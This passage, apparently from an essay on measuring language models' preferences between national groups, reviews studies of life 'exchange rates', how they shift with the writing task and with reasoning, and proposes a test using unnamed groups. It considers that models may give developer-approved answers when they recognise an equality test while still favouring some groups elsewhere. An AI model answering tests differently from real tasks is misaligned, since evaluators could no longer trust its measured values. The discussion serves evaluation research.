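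Both results could be accurate. A model might lean slightly towards one group when it must choose, and still select "No preference" whenever that option is available. People do this too, and "No preference" may be a fair description of a weak preference. But the option also makes it easy for a model to give the answer its developers would approve of, whatever it would do in a real rescue.

The "No preference" option would be more informative if the groups differed in size. If the choice is between ten Americans and nine Japanese people, an agent that counts every life equally should choose the ten. An agent that still picks "No preference" is declining to compare the groups rather than valuing their members equally, so it would be little help in deciding which boat to send first in a flood.

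### Exchange rates that depend on the task

People seldom ask a language model directly which lives it prefers, but it makes choices when they ask it to write something. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether the writing task changes those choices. They gave five models the same pairs of options, either with no task or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The prompt didn't tell the model to play a different character. Each model could write up to 768 tokens (words or fragments of words) of reasoning before choosing A or B. The researchers collected over 1.2 million choices.

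One experiment used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit utilities to 50 outcomes. The general ranking of different kinds of outcome stayed much the same across tasks, but the ranking within a kind often changed. The median exchange rate shifted by a factor of 2.47. This median covers many kinds of outcome, not only lives in different countries.

A shift of that size could reverse a modest group preference. Suppose a model values one Northerner as much as two Southerners when it writes a news article. In another task, a shift by a factor of 2.47 could raise that rate to nearly five to one or lower it to about 0.8 to one, in which case the model would favour Southerners. Such a shift would not reverse a preference of ten to one, but it would reverse the rates that Nostalgebraist found after stating the deaths.

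In the other experiment, models compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which has better "vibes", which has a more interesting culture and which is more democratic. For each question and model, Trhlik and colleagues then compared the choices made in each pair of tasks. The choices differed significantly in 37% of these 300 comparisons, and in 31% of those about factual matters such as life expectancy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task, with significant differences in 33 of its 60 comparisons, while the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, had 15. Greater capability therefore seems to have made these preferences less stable across tasks.

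Some of the changes followed a pattern. On the subjective questions, the average gap in rank between richer "Global North" countries and poorer "Global South" ones moved by 1.9 places, out of 15, depending on the task. Every model favored Global North countries more than its average when given no task, and Global South countries more than its average when writing for a video blog. A question without a task is therefore not a neutral baseline, and a survey that uses only such questions may consistently miss how models treat groups in other tasks. However, these questions were about culture and institutions, and a model can rate one country's culture as more interesting without valuing its citizens' lives more.

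This instability affects what to expect from an ontology shift. The rescue agent has only a single bonus of 0.5 to reassign after the shift, but a language model may have many leanings that depend on the situation, and deleting a category could remove some of them and leave others.

### Rankings by influence and trust

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, a public website from 2026, covers the newer models Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. It follows the method of Mazeika and colleagues, several of whom work at the Center. The dashboard presents each model with every pair of countries in both orders, then turns the results into a ranking with the formula used for chess ratings. A country rated 400 points above another should win ten of every eleven comparisons with it.

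For countries, the dashboard uses two questions: which country's growing influence on the world the model would welcome more, and which country it trusts more to be a force for good. Neither is about lives, and someone could consider a government dangerous and still think its citizens deserve rescue as much as anyone. In Gert's account of impartiality, these rankings concern a different respect in which a model might be partial. They also contain no quantities, so nobody can convert them into exchange rates.

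A separate board for prominent people includes the question "Who do you care about more?" This is closer to a test of partiality, but it compares famous individuals rather than members of groups, and those individuals' conduct may affect the answer.

The rankings are limited evidence of a model's considered views because the Center switched off the models' built-in reasoning and left out refusals. Each model did write a brief reason before choosing. But if a model refused most comparisons, its ranking would reflect only the few it answered and would not show its general reluctance to compare countries.

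### What happens when models reason first

In his reply to Nostalgebraist, Mazeika also said that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates "much closer to 1". He compared this to the difference between people's quick reactions and their slower, more careful thinking. He expected to add the result to the paper soon.

The NeurIPS version has no section on it. Its checks cover language, typing errors, phrasing, option labels, long technical documents and sampling settings, and models are still told to answer the survey question with only a letter. The only source for the result is therefore a remark in an online discussion, without figures or a list of models. One reader took the remark to mean that the effect disappears entirely in reasoning models, but "much closer to 1" could equally describe a fall from ten to two.

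If the result holds, it has at least three possible explanations. The most hopeful is that reasoning makes models more impartial. A model that works through the choice may find no reason to value one nationality above another, and apply a general principle instead. This would resemble Ngo's value systematization, in which a broad value replaces several narrow ones.

Alternatively, reasoning may give a model time to recognise that a question is about equality. Developers train models to say that all lives have equal value, and a question that sets 600 Christians against 500 Muslims is obviously about equality. A model could then give the answer it was trained to give in the survey but still favour one group in tasks that aren't obviously about equality.

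The third possibility is that reasoning helps the model understand the question. A model that reasons first may realise that the people it doesn't choose will die. Nostalgebraist's version stated this outright, and it also brought the rates closer to 1 without any reasoning. If this explanation is right, the model's values never changed, and the original rates were too high because the model had misread the question.

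The evidence gives some support to the second explanation, but it isn't conclusive. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had models divide money in simple games. Most of the models favoured equal splits, and their estimated dislike of inequality was stronger than that of people in similar experiments. The estimates come from a standard formula that subtracts a penalty from a player's payoff for each dollar of inequality. An even split is the best choice for a player dividing a fixed sum if the penalty is more than 50 cents for each dollar they are ahead.

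The models' choices became more self-interested when the researchers hid the social context. A model with a settled commitment to equality should have kept splitting evenly as long as it could tell that someone else would receive the rest. These games concern fairness between the model and another player, so they are only indirect evidence about favouritism between groups.

Research on reasoning and moral judgement is mixed. The AI Report's *Research Finds LLM 'Thinking Mode' Has Minimal Impact on Moral Judgments* summarises a May 2026 paper that compared five models' quick and reasoned answers. With reasoning, three models judged more consistently across demographic groups and none judged less consistently, which fits the first explanation. But reasoning changed the models' verdicts less often than it changed the ethical theory they cited, so some of its effect was on how they justified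 their answers.

Reasoning also affects answers that have nothing to do with equality. When Khan and colleagues had models explain themselves before rating job applicants' cover letters, the ratings shifted significantly on three of six cultural dimensions, such as whether a letter emphasised long-term or short-term goals. A change in exchange rates when a model reasons is therefore not enough alone to show moral reflection.

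Studies of hiring decisions provide some evidence that reasoning doesn't reliably make models impartial. Asking for reasons didn't consistently narrow the gaps between ethnic groups in the Singapore résumé study, and Karvonen and Marks found racial and gender gaps that the models' written reasoning never mentioned. In those tasks, the candidate's group was only a detail in a longer document. The models Trhlik and colleagues tested also reasoned before every choice, and their exchange rates still depended heavily on the task.

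Which rate matters in practice depends on how people use the model. A system that makes life-and-death decisions will probably reason about them, since reasoning improves performance on most tasks. However, one commenter pointed out that war and emergency medicine are urgent, so an operator might choose a model that answers at once.

### A test with unnamed groups

Removing the group names would help separate these explanations and bring the surveys closer to an ontology shift. A tester could describe people by features that suggest their nationality, such as names, home towns and languages. Each description would state the number of people in danger and make clear that anyone the model doesn't choose will die, so that a misreading couldn't explain the result. The tester would then calculate exchange rates with and without reasoning.

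The calculation has to allow for mistakes about who belongs to which group. Suppose a model values one Japanese life as much as six American ones when told the nationalities, and that features indicate the right nationality nine times in ten. If the model weighs each person by the probability of each nationality, someone with Japanese features counts for 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5, and someone with American features for 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5. The measured rate would then be 5.5 / 1.5, or about 3.7. A drop from 6 to 3.7 would therefore mean that the preference had fully rebound to the features, not that it had partly dissolved.

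The predicted rates are:

| What is going on | Named, no reasoning | Named, reasoning | Unnamed, no reasoning | Unnamed, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning makes the model impartial | 6 | Near 1 | 3.7 | Near 1 |
| Reasoning lets it recognise a question about equality | 6 | Near 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| The preference was only for the group's name | 6 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

The tester would need to check separately that the model can infer nationality from the descriptions. If it can't, rates near 1 wouldn't be evidence about its values. As with the northern accent, some descriptions should also state that a person with Japanese features is American, to separate the effect of the features from the effect of nationality.

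A capable model might still infer the purpose of the test from a prompt that pairs a Japanese name with an American one. To avoid this, the tester could show one case at a time and ask how urgently to send help. No prompt would then contrast groups, and the preference would show up only in the averages over many cases.
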